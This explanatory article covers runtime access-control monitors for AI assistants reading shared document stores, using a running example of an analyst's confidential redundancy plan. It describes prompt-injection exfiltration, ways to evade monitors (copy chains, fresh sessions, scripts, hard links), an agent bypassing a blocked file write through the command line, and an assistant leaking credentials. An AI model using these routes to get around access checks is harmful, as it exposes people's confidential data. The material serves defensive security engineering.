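# Runtime enforcement of data-access restrictions on AI systems that read from shared stores

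## Shared stores, access rules and the reference monitor

Runtime enforcement of data-access restrictions means checking, while a program runs, whether it is allowed to read or write each piece of data it requests. Operating systems and databases have done this for decades. The problem has come back because firms now connect language models to their document collections, databases and file systems, and let the models fetch whatever a task seems to need. These stores hold data belonging to many people, and few users are allowed to see all of it.

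For example, a firm might keep 10,000 passages of text in one searchable collection of reports, contracts, minutes and personnel papers. Mara, an analyst, is allowed to read 400 of them, including one confidential redundancy plan, because she is working out what the plan would cost. Her colleague Ben is allowed to read a different set that does not include the plan. Mara uses an AI assistant, a language model that can search the collection and write to a notes area she shares with Ben.

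The collection and the notes area are both *shared stores*, which are collections of data that several people or programs use under different permissions. Each passage and each note is an *object*. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), define a *principal* as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and hence as the unit of accountability. Mara and Ben are principals. Whether the assistant is also a principal or only borrows Mara's permissions is a question of delegation with more than one workable answer. An *access* is one read or write of one object by one principal. The *policy* is the set of rules that determine which principals may do what to which objects, and under which conditions.

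### Ways of storing the rules

The simplest picture of a policy is an *access matrix*, a table with a row for every principal and a column for every object. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, printed one and credited it to Graham and Denning. A corner of the firm's matrix might look like this:

| | Redundancy plan | Sales report | Supplier contract | Shared notes |
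|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | read | read | – | read, write |
| Ben | – | read | read | read, write |

An empty cell means access is denied. Saltzer and Schroeder favor this default because a mistake in a mechanism that grants access by explicit permission usually causes a wrongful refusal, and the person refused complains. When a mechanism lists exclusions instead, a mistake lets someone in and nobody notices. The default matters in a store of 10,000 passages because there will always be a few that no one has thought about properly.

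Few systems store the matrix in this form. With 500 employees, the firm's matrix would have five million cells, most of them empty. An *access control list* stores one column of the matrix with the object it applies to, so the plan has a list of the people who may read it. This makes it easy to find out who can see the plan, but someone has to check 10,000 lists to find out what Mara can see. If Mara changes jobs, an administrator may have to edit 400 of them.

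With *role-based access control*, the firm gives permissions to roles such as "analyst" and assigns people to those roles, so Mara's move requires only a single change. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) built a typical set of roles for their test databases: one gives access to everything, another to only some tables, a third to selected columns in all tables, and the last to a few harmless tables and aggregates. But roles are too coarse for some cases. Mara is allowed to read the redundancy plan because of one assignment, while most analysts are not, so the firm has to either create a role for her or make an exception.

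*Attribute-based access control* uses a rule to compute the answer at the moment of the request, rather than storing it in a cell. The rule considers properties of the principal, the object and the circumstances. For example, anyone assigned to a project may read that project's passages while the project is open. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed the idea before it had this name, describing a file that users may open only on weekdays between nine and four, and a salary file that shows only salaries under $15,000. A new passage falls under the right rule as soon as it has the right properties, which is convenient in a store that grows daily, but a wrong tag silently produces a wrong permission. Real systems mix all three methods.

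### The reference monitor

A policy has no effect until some component applies it. *Access Control Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes the protection system, which specifies who may do what, from the *reference monitor*, which enforces that specification.

Anderson's report introduced that term in addressing a security problem at the Air Force, which wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. Until then, the Air Force had mostly relied on keeping outsiders away from the machine, which does not stop a user with a legitimate account from writing a program to seize control of the operating system. The report proposed checking every reference by a program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson required the mechanism that performs these checks to be tamper-proof, to always run, and to be small enough to analyse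 and test completely. The passage on proving a design correct adds that nothing may circumvent the mechanism.

Later accounts usually list four properties. The monitor must be *non-bypassable*. A check in the search function does little to protect the 10,000 passages if the assistant can open a backup folder that holds copies of them. The monitor must be *always invoked*, with no mode or special caller exempt from the check. It must be *tamper-proof*, so the assistant cannot edit the permission lists. It must also be *evaluable*, which is Anderson's point about size. The first two properties overlap heavily, and Anderson's shorter list treats them more or less as one.

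The report applied its requirements to a real machine, the HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write a file, however, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the register's check suspended, so the check did not always run. The operating system itself did not meet the requirements for a monitor either. With its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it a number of times. Anderson thought such machines could serve people who could only send queries, if the builders were trustworthy, but could not safely serve people who could write programs. This distinction still matters because an assistant that can only call a search function resembles the first kind of user,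 while one that can write and run code resembles the second.

Saltzer and Schroeder turned the second of Anderson's requirements into a design principle, *complete mediation*, which requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. The principle applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running, and it requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. It also gives designers reason to be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check. If the system remembers that Mara was allowed to read the plan this morning and skips the check this afternoon, it could let her read the plan even though someone withdrew her permission at noon.

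Their principle of *least privilege* is that every program and user should operate with only the privileges the job needs. This limits the damage from a wrong decision, though it doesn't make any single decision more accurate. A mistake by Mara's assistant can expose at most 400 passages if it runs with her permissions, but all 10,000 if it runs with an administrator's.

### When a language model does the reading

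An ordinary reporting program has fixed queries, so an engineer can read them beforehand and grant the program exactly the tables they touch. The assistant writes its requests as it works, basing each one partly on the results of the last, so nobody can list in advance which passages it will ask for. This makes least privilege hard to apply, because nobody knows at the start what access the task will need. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the model as a black box that may attempt any action, and its guarantee depends entirely on the monitor around the model.

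The assistant also often searches without naming a particular document. It sends a question such as "staffing costs next year", and the search function returns the passages closest in meaning. If Ben asked such an assistant that question, the redundancy plan might well be the top result, though he has never heard of it. The monitor therefore has to deal with whatever passages the search returns. *Permit* (2026) describes two common practices in such systems, filtering the retrieved documents and redacting sensitive fields in the final answer. Filtering is safer because it keeps the plan away from the model, whereas redaction lets the model read the plan and then depends on catching every trace of it in the answer, including paraphrases.

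Everything the model reads goes into its *context*, the text it receives as input when it produces its next words. This includes the developer's instructions, Mara's question and every retrieved passage. *Kairos* (2026), which presents a monitor for AI agents, stresses that nothing in the context systematically separates instructions from data. Once the assistant has read the plan, anything it writes may draw on the plan, and the wording of a note may not reveal this. Palumbo and colleagues take a cautious approach in their system, recording each model output as depending on every message in the history the model received. For the same reason, it matters whether a check comes before or after a read. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) lists "mediated reads" among the conditions for its security proofs, meaning that untrusted content may enter the context only after the monitor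 has allowed the read. A later check can still stop the assistant from acting on a passage, but it cannot keep the passage out of the context.

Finally, text that the model reads can steer it, and an attack that exploits this is called *prompt injection*. If somebody plants a sentence in one of Mara's 400 passages telling any assistant that reads it to copy the redundancy plan into the shared notes, the assistant may do so. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why this is harder to fix than the older attack in which a web visitor types database commands into a form. A database engine distinguishes commands from data, so programmers can force a visitor's text to count as data. A language model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. David C thinks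 it quite possible that the problem will never be fully fixed, and advises designers to focus on deterministic safeguards outside the model.

### Why a rule in the prompt enforces nothing

Suppose the firm connects the assistant through an account that can read all 10,000 passages, and adds a line to the prompt telling it to use only passages that Mara may read. This is easy, and many developers do something similar. *ActPlane* (2026) examined the instruction files that 64 popular software projects keep for coding agents and classed 64% of the statements in them as policies. But because the line is only text in the context, it makes a forbidden read less likely, and nothing blocks the read if the model attempts it anyway.

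Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, apply Anderson's criteria to such rules and find that the rules meet none of them. The model might not follow the rule, so the rule can be bypassed. The rule reaches the model through the same channel as the data it is meant to govern, so planted text can override it. Its effect also depends on a neural network that nobody can inspect well enough to verify. The paper argues this rather than measuring it, and leaves open how often a good model breaks a clear rule.

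Palumbo and colleagues compared prompt instructions with a monitor in two small tests. In the first, they gave an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini a set of classified files and an email tool, and asked it to summarise an outside document that contained planted instructions. With a prompt forbidding it to leak data, the agent sent top-secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials, after accepting the planted claim that a compliance audit required it. With a monitor checking each action, no leak occurred in five trials under any of the three configurations tested, and the agent still completed every harmless task. Five trials with one small model are enough to show that a prompt can fail badly, but they are little help in estimating how often stronger models would fail. The second test used a system of several agents that analyse drug safety. In 15 trials, the agents made 40 unauthorised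 accesses to data from the US Food and Drug Administration under prompt instructions, and none with the monitor.

Models make access errors even when no one is attacking them. Klisura and colleagues gave models a database layout, a user's permissions and a question, and asked them to write the query or refuse. On one of the two test collections, GPT-4o-mini, with no worked examples in its prompt, refused about 71% of the requests it should have refused. When a second model call checked the finished query, the figure rose to 86%. Longer policies made every arrangement less reliable. Newer models have long since overtaken these small ones, so the percentages are probably out of date. To establish the correct answers, the researchers wrote an ordinary program that compares the tables and columns a query needs with those the user's role allows. If a program like that were put in front of the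 database as the access check, enforcement would not depend on how well the model understood the policy.

Prompt rules are still useful because an assistant that knows the policy will attempt fewer forbidden reads and waste less time on refusals. Enforcement can also reduce the number of legitimate tasks an assistant completes. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, by adding their monitor to a defence that repeats the user's request in the prompt. Successful attacks fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of tasks completed when no one was attacking also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. A monitor also doesn't correct a bad policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), which argues for moving enforcement out of the model and into a deterministic monitor, notes that the strong guarantees of existing systems all depend on someone having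 supplied the right rules.

### Where designs differ

After placing the check outside the model, designers still have to choose which accesses it covers, when it runs, and what happens to the data afterwards.

A monitor inside the search function detects only searches, so a script can bypass it by opening the underlying files directly. Li and colleagues observed one coding agent use the command line to complete a write that its file tool had blocked. The monitor can either hold each read until it decides whether to allow it, or record the reads and decide later, before the assistant's work takes effect.

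The access matrix helps least with the last choice. In the planted-sentence attack, Mara is allowed to read the redundancy plan and to write to the shared notes. If the assistant acts with her permissions, a monitor that applies the matrix without error will allow both steps, and Ben can then open the notes and read the plan. Preventing this requires some control over information after it has been released to someone entitled to it. Saltzer and Schroeder called this "putting strings on information", and in 1975 they reported that few computer systems could do it and that their mechanisms were incomplete.

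## Whose permission counts, and how the rules are written

The firm has to decide whose permissions the monitor checks when the assistant requests a passage. If Mara asks the assistant to estimate the cost of the redundancy plan, the monitor could check the assistant's own permissions, Mara's permissions, the overlap between the two, or a part of that overlap chosen for this one task. Each choice wrongly allows some requests and wrongly refuses others.

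### Four answers to one request

A *service account* is a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. If the assistant uses one, it has the same permissions whoever is asking. Mara needs the plan, so the account must be able to read it, and then the assistant can also read it when Ben asks about staffing costs. If the firm removes the account's access to the plan, the assistant can't leak it to Ben, but it also can't use it to help Mara. With 500 employees, the firm ends up either giving the account access to nearly all 10,000 passages or limiting it to those everyone may see. A service account suits an agent that doesn't act for a particular person. In a technical brief on its database's access controls, Oracle (2026) gives the example of an inventory agent that predicts restocking needs and has no access to customer records.

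Norm Hardy named the underlying problem the *confused deputy* in 1988. He described a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The billing records were in the same directory. A user with no right to access them named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records. It had used its own authority to carry out a request from someone who lacked that authority. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) lists the confused deputy among the threats to AI agents, and its definition also covers an agent that uses its access for a purpose nobody intended.

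If the assistant runs with Mara's full rights instead, it can reach her 400 passages and no others. When Ben uses it, it runs with his rights and cannot reach the plan. But a planted sentence can still make the assistant a confused deputy, acting for the attacker with Mara's authority. She might need only a dozen passages for her estimate, so the other 388 are exposed to this attack for no benefit.

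Mara's rights can also be too narrow. She might need a department's average salary but not be allowed to see individual salaries. Oracle's brief describes *controlled privilege elevation* for such cases. A trusted procedure gets extra rights only while it computes the average, and it returns only the result. The database can refuse those extra rights to any query the agent writes itself.

Under the *intersection* of rights, an access goes ahead only if both Mara and the assistant have permission. MongoDB's *The Three Questions Agent Security Has to Answer* (2026) adds the permissions of the tool the agent is calling. If the firm bars assistants from medical records, and 30 of Mara's 400 passages are medical records, the assistant can reach the other 370. The rule is too strict if the estimate depends on long-term sick pay, which Mara would then have to look up by hand. It is also too loose,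 because Mara and the assistant may both read the plan and write to the shared notes, so the planted sentence still works.

A product that offers to "combine" user and agent rights may instead grant the union of the two sets, which permits more than either set alone. In Oracle's example, an agent prepares a sales analysis from customer records that the sales representative may see and pricing rules that only the agent may see. For Mara, a union would bring back part of the service-account problem, since the assistant could quote her a passage that she has no right to read.

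The last option narrows the intersection of permissions to what the task needs. For the cost estimate, the policy might allow access to the plan, eleven payroll passages and a private folder for Mara's drafts. The planted sentence can no longer cause a write to the shared notes, because the task doesn't include one. But the policy will also wrongly block the assistant if the plan depends on a pension agreement that nobody thought to include.

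Narrowing doesn't help when the task itself needs both the read and the write that the attack uses. If Mara asks for a budget note for Ben that draws partly on the plan, the policy has to let the assistant read the plan and write to the shared notes. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that limits an agent to the tool calls its task requires, and notes that the system can't stop attacks that stay within those limits. Even so, the narrowed intersection exposes the least data of the four. It requires somebody to write a policy for every request, and the monitor must receive both Mara's identity and the assistant's.

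### Carrying Mara's identity to the data

Many systems lose the user's identity at the first step. As MongoDB describes the usual sequence, Mara signs in to the assistant, which then reaches every tool through one account shared by all users. The database logs her read under the assistant's name and cannot distinguish her requests from Ben's. Oracle says firms do this because they keep employee accounts in a central identity system and don't want to copy every one into the database, so the application logs in once with a powerful account. More than one team told MongoDB that it ran on shared credentials and could not guarantee that one user's request would never cross into another's. Both companies sell products that address the problem, but a firm can test for it by following one request and seeing whose name reaches the database.

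The usual remedy is a delegated *access token*, a signed statement from the identity system of who is asking and what they may do. It is unrelated to the text tokens a model predicts. If the assistant forwarded Mara's own token to every tool, any tool that received it could use it elsewhere in her name. MongoDB recommends OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a standard that lets the assistant exchange her token for a new one before each call. The new token still identifies Mara, but it names an *audience*, the one service that should accept it, and it can carry fewer permissions. If an attacker takes over the search tool, the payroll system should reject the token they get from it.

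The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools and data, takes the same approach. According to MongoDB, MCP's authorization specification forbids servers from passing tokens through and requires tokens bound to an audience. The protection fails if a service accepts any correctly signed token without checking the audience, or if the new token carries all the permissions of the old one. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that the protocol's revision of 28 July 2026 also requires each request to name its method and tool in the HTTP headers, so a gateway can identify the tool an agent is calling. A valid token establishes that Mara is asking and the headers identify the tool, but the search tool still needs a policy to choose among the 10,000 passages.

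Delegation gets harder when the assistant hands part of the job to another agent. MongoDB proposes that every handoff produce a signed record of the whole chain back to Mara, and that each agent in the chain have fewer permissions than the one before it, but says few customers are asking for this yet. Standards are also at an early stage. In February 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative focused on agent identity and authorization. MongoDB wrote in July that there was no industry-standard set of controls for autonomous systems.

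### Rules about a single request

Once the monitor has the right identities, it needs rules in a form that a program can evaluate. AWS designed the policy language Cedar for this and released it as open source with AWS's *Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control* (2023). Cedar supports both roles and attributes. Two rules are enough for the intersection in Mara's case, with invented names for the firm's data:

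```
permit (principal, action == Action::"ReadPassage", resource)
when { principal.projects.contains(resource.project) };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"ReadPassage", resource)
when { context.viaAssistant && resource.kind == "medical" };
```

The `permit` rule lets employees read passages from their own projects, and the `forbid` rule stops assistants from reading medical records. Cedar denies any request that no `permit` rule matches, and a matching `forbid` rule overrides any `permit`. The conditions can refer to properties of the person, the passage and the circumstances sent with the request.

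Cedar evaluates each request separately, so the same request always gets the same answer whatever happened before it, which makes the rules easier to analyse. Hicks describes in *Cedar* how the developers modelled the engine in Dafny, a language for proving programs correct, and proved security properties of the model. They then ran millions of automated tests to check that the working code agreed with the model. This is good evidence that Cedar applies a policy as written, but it doesn't measure how well a particular policy protects data. AWS later adopted Cedar for its agent platform, AgentCore, because people can read the rules and automated tools can analyse them.

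Progent's rules are about tool calls. Each one allows or forbids a named tool, sets conditions on the arguments, and specifies what happens to a blocked call. In simplified notation:

```
allow  post_note when { folder = "mara-drafts" }
forbid post_note when { folder = "shared" },
       fallback return "Save this in Mara's drafts."
```

Conditions in Progent's rules can compare numbers, test whether a value is in a list, or match a text pattern. Progent applies `forbid` rules before `allow` rules and blocks a call that matches neither. The fallback for a blocked call can stop the agent, ask the user, or return a message so that the agent can try something else.

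Shi and colleagues found that Progent cut the rate of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. But these results are weak evidence of how well Progent restricts reading. In the AgentDojo test, the researchers let the agent use non-sensitive, read-only tools freely, so Progent mostly blocked harmful actions that came after the read. Its rules also check only a tool call's arguments, not what the tool returns. A rule can permit the search "staffing costs next year", but it can't keep the plan out of the results unless the search tool accepts a permission filter as an argument.

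AgentSpec, another rule language for agents, has a similar limitation. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) groups it with Cedar and Progent as systems that check each tool call against written rules without tracking where data has gone.

### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Sistla and colleagues use an example to show why this matters. An agent may read a company's inventory file and may upload a status report to GitHub, a site for sharing code, but it must not send the inventory there. The agent uploads the report, overwrites the report file with the inventory, and runs the same upload command again. The monitor should allow the first upload and refuse the second.

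Mara's assistant could do the same with files. Suppose it may read the redundancy plan and may post `summary.txt` to the notes server. A Cedar rule can permit the post by naming the file:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"PostNote", resource)
when { context.input.file == "drafts/summary.txt" };
```

If the assistant copies the plan into `summary.txt`, the name stays the same and Cedar still permits the post. OpenShell, NVIDIA's system for confining agents, has the same limitation. Its policy lists the folders an agent may read or write, the sites it may contact and the programs it may use to contact them. In the example from Sistla and colleagues, each step uses a permitted folder, site and program, and no field in the policy connects the body of the upload to the inventory file.

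Dogwood, which AWS released in 2026, extends Cedar with conditions on the agent's earlier actions. Besides asking whether something happened within a period, a rule can count events or add up their values. In Dogwood, Mara's firm could write:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"PostNote", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h Action::"CopyFile"::request {
    input.src: "plans/redundancy.txt",
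    input.dst: context.input.file
  }
};
```

This refuses to post any file into which the assistant copied the plan during the past 24 hours. Tether, the system that Sistla and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, attaches a label to each file instead:

```
"plans/redundancy.txt" exact ↦ Confidential

rule protect_notes : on uploadNet(src, dest)
  if σ[src, content] ⊑ Staff
  then allow else deny "confidential text"
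```

Here σ[src, content] is the current label on the file's contents, and ⊑ means "no more restrictive than". When the assistant copies a file, Tether updates the label of the destination *d*:

σ(*d*) = σ(*src*) ⊔ loc(*d*)

The symbol ⊔ gives the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both of the labels it joins, and loc(*d*) is a label belonging to the destination folder. If the plan is Confidential and the folder is Staff, the copy becomes Confidential, and so does a copy of the copy. The four languages then treat the post as follows:

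| | Before any copy | After one copy | After two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenShell | allows | allows | allows |
| Cedar | allows | allows | allows |
| Dogwood, with the rule above | allows | refuses for 24 hours | allows |
| Tether | allows | refuses | refuses |

Dogwood fails on two copies because the assistant copied the plan into a temporary file and then copied that file into the summary, so no single event connects the plan to the summary. The firm can add separate rules for chains of two and three copies. If an agent has *m* ways of copying a file, covering chains of up to *k* copies takes *m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ patterns, or 39 when both *m* and *k* are three. AgentCore allows only three temporal operators per policy, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*. Each copy in a chain uses one, so rules of this form can follow at most three copies on AgentCore. A broader Dogwood rule could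 refuse every file written after the assistant read the plan, but this would also block files with nothing confidential in them.

AgentCore keeps Dogwood's history separately for each session, and the calling program chooses the session's identifier. A new session starts with an empty history. AWS warns that starting one resets limits on the number of calls, and the copying rule has the same weakness. If the assistant could start its own sessions, it could copy the plan in one and post the summary in the next.

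Tether's advantage is smaller when text passes through the model, because Tether tracks what a model has read and rewritten much less precisely than files that a command copies directly. If the assistant reads the plan and summarizes it in its own words, there is no copying event for Dogwood to match. Tether therefore keeps a label on the agent's context. Reading the plan raises that label, every later write inherits it, and the full version of the upload rule also checks it. No published rule lowers the label, so after reading the plan the assistant could not post any notes, even about the office party.

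### How Tether performed

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. Tether blocked all 344 runs that contained an attack. It also stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. In 50 of these, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to, and in seven it had contacted a site not mentioned in the task. The researchers consider these 57 refusals correct. The remaining 17 came from commands such as a text search across every folder, which opens confidential files whether or not the agent uses their contents.

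The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could trace and interpret every action. The researchers left out runs with background processes or database queries, which matters for a firm whose shared store is a database. They also left out attacks that break no rule about where data flows, such as a malicious change to code that the agent was supposed to edit. They estimate that 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require judging the content. They also refined the policy by testing drafts on benchmark runs until it stopped blocking too many harmless ones, so Tether would probably make more mistakes under a new policy in a new firm.

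### Letting a model write or apply the policy

Few firms could have a person write a separate policy for every request. Progent therefore has a language model write the policy from the user's request and a list of the available tools. The model writes the first policy before the agent has read anything from the store, so planted text there can't influence that policy. In Mara's case, the model would allow access to the plan, the payroll passages and the drafts folder.

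The harder part comes when the assistant finds the reference to the pension agreement and needs more access. A model proposes an updated policy, this time after seeing text that an attacker may have written. Progent then uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together, to compare the new policy *P′* with the old one *P*. If *A(P)* is the set of tool calls that *P* allows, the update takes effect automatically only when

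*A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*

Every call that the new policy *P′* allows must already be allowed under the old policy *P*. For each tool, the solver looks for arguments that *P′* allows but *P* does not. If the update adds permission to post in the shared notes, the solver will find such arguments, and the update needs approval. Planted text can still cause the model to remove permissions, which might stop Mara's task but won't expose anything.

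The check helps only if someone rejects an expansion when it should be rejected. In the main tests, Shi and colleagues set Progent to approve every expansion, to simulate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the reduction in attack success to 1.0% on AgentDojo measures how well GPT-4o wrote policies. Attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time when the first policy was left unchanged, and never when a person reviewed that policy and every expansion. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had fairly little to do. On ASB, most failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, and the researchers doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust.

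*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that planted text in a tool's results could lead Progent to loosen its own restrictions. The paper appears to describe an earlier version of Progent. The solver addresses this problem when a person or a fixed rule reviews the expansions, but not when Progent approves them all.

A firm can also skip the formal rules and have a model judge each action. Sistla and colleagues tested this with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code that has a second model review proposed commands. They ran it using Claude Sonnet 5, once with its default instructions and once with Tether's complete policy included as text.

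| | Attacks caught, MonitoringBenchHonest | Harmless runs stopped | Attacks caught, LinuxArena | Harmless runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 2.3% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Auto Mode, default | 86.9% | 35.3% | 97.9% | 5.7% |
| Auto Mode with the policy | 82.4% | 14.7% | 98.6% | 1.7% |

Giving the model the policy made it interrupt fewer harmless runs on both benchmarks, and on LinuxArena it interrupted fewer than Tether did. But it missed 37 of the 344 attacks across the two benchmarks, compared with 29 under the default instructions. It sometimes allowed requests to sites that weren't on the policy's list. Neither version caught attacks hidden inside scripts, since the command line doesn't show what a script will do. The verdict on the same run could also change between attempts.

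This comparison favours Tether because it leaves out attacks that only a judgement about content could catch. A model might notice that a harmless-looking note reveals the redundancy plan, which no rule about file names would detect. For access decisions, though, it seems better to have the model write rules than apply them, because a person or a solver can inspect a written policy before it takes effect, which isn't possible with a verdict reached only when the agent acts. *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes how AWS also takes this approach, turning ordinary language into Dogwood rules.

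### What formal analysis can catch

Progent's solver checks whether one policy allows more than another, but not whether the first policy was sensible. Tether can check a policy against a stated goal. Its benchmark policy has 24 rules, and the researchers proved seven properties of it in Lean, a language in which a small program verifies every step of a proof. One property is that if the agent's context contains no secret data at the start of a run, none ever enters it, however many steps the agent takes. A language model wrote the proofs, but a mistaken proof would fail Lean's check, so the model's errors waste time without producing false guarantees. If a policy lacks the desired property, the model can look for a sequence of actions that violates that property.

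Cedar's analysis tools would be most useful for Dogwood's conditions about history, but InfoQ reports that they don't work on them. It also describes an error that is easy to make when writing such conditions. In its example, a rule caps an agent's transfers at $5,000 by adding up the transfers that have completed. The agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. None has completed, so the total is zero each time and all three go through. A rule that adds up requests instead would refuse the third. The two versions differ by a single word, and both work correctly when the transfers happen one after another.

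Proofs about a policy also assume that the monitor describes the agent's actions correctly. Tether runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system and uses the operating system's records to work out whether the command read, copied or sent anything. Sistla and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, try to get around it on ten tasks. Attacks on the first version succeeded 40% of the time. One of the gaps was that Tether didn't track hard links, which give one file a second name. After two rounds of repairs, no attack succeeded.

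A proof also cannot reveal a wrong label. Tether's benchmark policy treats a file that matches no labelling rule as public and allows an action that matches no access rule. If nobody at Mara's firm labels the redundancy plan, the assistant can post it to the shared notes and all seven proofs remain valid.

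## Which reads and writes a monitor can see

Tether blocked every attack in its tests, but Sistla and colleagues had left out the runs in which it couldn't trace every action. A good rule has no effect on an access that never reaches the monitor, so a firm needs to measure two things separately. Accuracy is the share of the monitor's decisions that are right. *Coverage* is the share of accesses on which it gets to decide:

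coverage = checked accesses ÷ all accesses

Suppose Mara's assistant makes 1,000 accesses in a day, and 50 of them break the firm's policy. A monitor that checks 600 accesses and decides every one correctly has perfect accuracy but only 60% coverage, and the other 400 go ahead unchecked. If violations are equally common among the checked and unchecked accesses, 20 of them get through. If planted text leads the assistant to fetch data with a script, and the monitor can't see what scripts do, all 50 might get through. A monitor that checks everything but misjudges one violation in ten lets five through.

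Formal proofs about monitors mostly concern the monitor's decisions about which actions to allow. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that the sequence of actions a monitor allows satisfies the rules, whatever the agent proposes. The proof assumes that the monitor intercepts the agent's actions and identifies them correctly.

Poor coverage can also make a monitor less accurate. The Dogwood rule against posting a copy of the redundancy plan works only if the monitor recorded the copying. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues that a monitor should observe actions even at points where it never blocks anything, because later decisions depend on the record of earlier actions.

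### What counts as an access

The fraction of reads and writes a monitor can see depends on what the firm counts as an access. A search that returns ten passages could be one access or ten. If a monitor approves the search but ignores the results, it has full coverage when the search counts as one access and almost none when each passage counts separately. The firm should count each passage because Mara's permissions apply to individual passages.

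In less obvious cases, a reasonable test is whether the assistant would have received a different answer if the protected object had been different or absent. By this test, a search listing that shows the title "Redundancy plan, Leeds office" is a read, even if nobody opens the file. If the firm decides that titles are harmless, it should write that into the policy.

A row count can reveal what rows contain, so the monitor should treat it as a read of every row that could have changed the count. If Ben asks how many passages mention both redundancies and his own department, and the answer is "one", he learns that such a passage exists and can ask narrower questions to learn more.

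A cached copy of the plan needs the same protection as the original. If the search tool keeps recent results in memory and answers Ben from them, the store receives no request. A firm that counted only requests to the store would then report full coverage even though Ben had read the plan.

An "access denied" error reveals that a document exists, whereas "not found" doesn't. In a notice about its Copilot assistant, Microsoft says users will see a message when an organisation's policy has restricted access to some content, including files and emails excluded because of their sensitivity labels. This is useful to someone like Mara, who may be entitled to read the file even though the assistant isn't, because she learns that her summary is incomplete. But if Ben got the same message after asking about redundancies, he would learn that restricted content on the subject exists. The system therefore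 needs a separate check of whether the user is allowed to see the message.

Finally, an assistant may read a whole file because it needs one line. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a coding assistant whose instructions directed it to a configuration file for an access token. The file also held production passwords and credentials for a human resources system. The assistant read the whole file in each of ten sessions over three weeks, each time sending its contents to an external AI service. A monitor that checks permission file by file could have approved every read. Each should count as a read of everything in the file, since all of it entered the context. The firm can avoid the problem by storing each secret as a separate object. Varsafe's *AI agents (MCP)*, the documentation for a tool that manages such secrets, describes an agent reading only the key the user asked for.

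### Four places for a monitor

A *gateway* is a separate program that receives the assistant's tool requests and passes them on to the tools. It can read the tool's name and full arguments, such as `read_file` and a particular path. It usually has little information about the conversation that led to the request. It also can't check traffic that takes another route, which may happen if the assistant starts a tool on its own machine. The firm has to trust that no other route exists and that each tool does what its name suggests.

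A monitor inside the agent program has more context because it can see the session as well as the arguments, so it can connect a payroll request to Mara's cost estimate. But it can't see what a tool does after the tool starts. A request to run `report.sh` looks harmless if the monitor has no record that the assistant wrote the script an hour earlier and put a forbidden upload in it.

This position also requires trusting a lot of surrounding code. *Agenra* (2026) presents a monitor whose decision-making core has properties proved in Lean, but ordinary Python code has to pass each call to that core. The design also relies on the tools' behaviour, the declarations of where data came from, and the decisions of scanners and human reviewers.

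A monitor at the store receives every request for the store's objects, whichever tool or script sent it. It also has access to the passages it is about to return, so the store is a natural place to check the ten search results one by one. But the monitor cannot detect the purpose of a request, so a query for the plan looks the same whether it comes from Mara's question or from a planted sentence. The monitor also relies on the identity attached to the request, which may be only that of a shared service account. It cannot control access to backups or exported copies.

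The fourth position is the operating-system *kernel*, which programs must go through to open files, start other programs or use the network. A kernel monitor can catch the upload inside `report.sh`, but it can see only that a certain process opened a certain file or contacted a certain address. If all 10,000 passages are in one database file, it can see the database program open that file but not which passage the assistant requested. If the database is on another machine, it can see only a network connection.

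*ActPlane* describes a kernel monitor that could enforce 607 (45%) of the 1,361 policies its researchers found in software projects' instruction files. Another 38% required inspecting file contents, and the remaining 17% concerned things like reasoning or writing style. Enforcement also depends on trusting the kernel and the privileged program that loads the rules before the agent starts.

The same researchers tested how much it helps a monitor to see inside scripts. They built 114 runs in which a coding agent broke a rule directly, through a script, or through an innocent-looking file that triggered the forbidden action. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while three systems that check tool calls detected between 34% and 40%, and almost none of those triggered through innocent-looking files. Most of ActPlane's misses came from badly written rules. After one round of corrections it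 detected 94.7%, but this figure is generous because the model that writes the rules had been shown the runs ActPlane missed.

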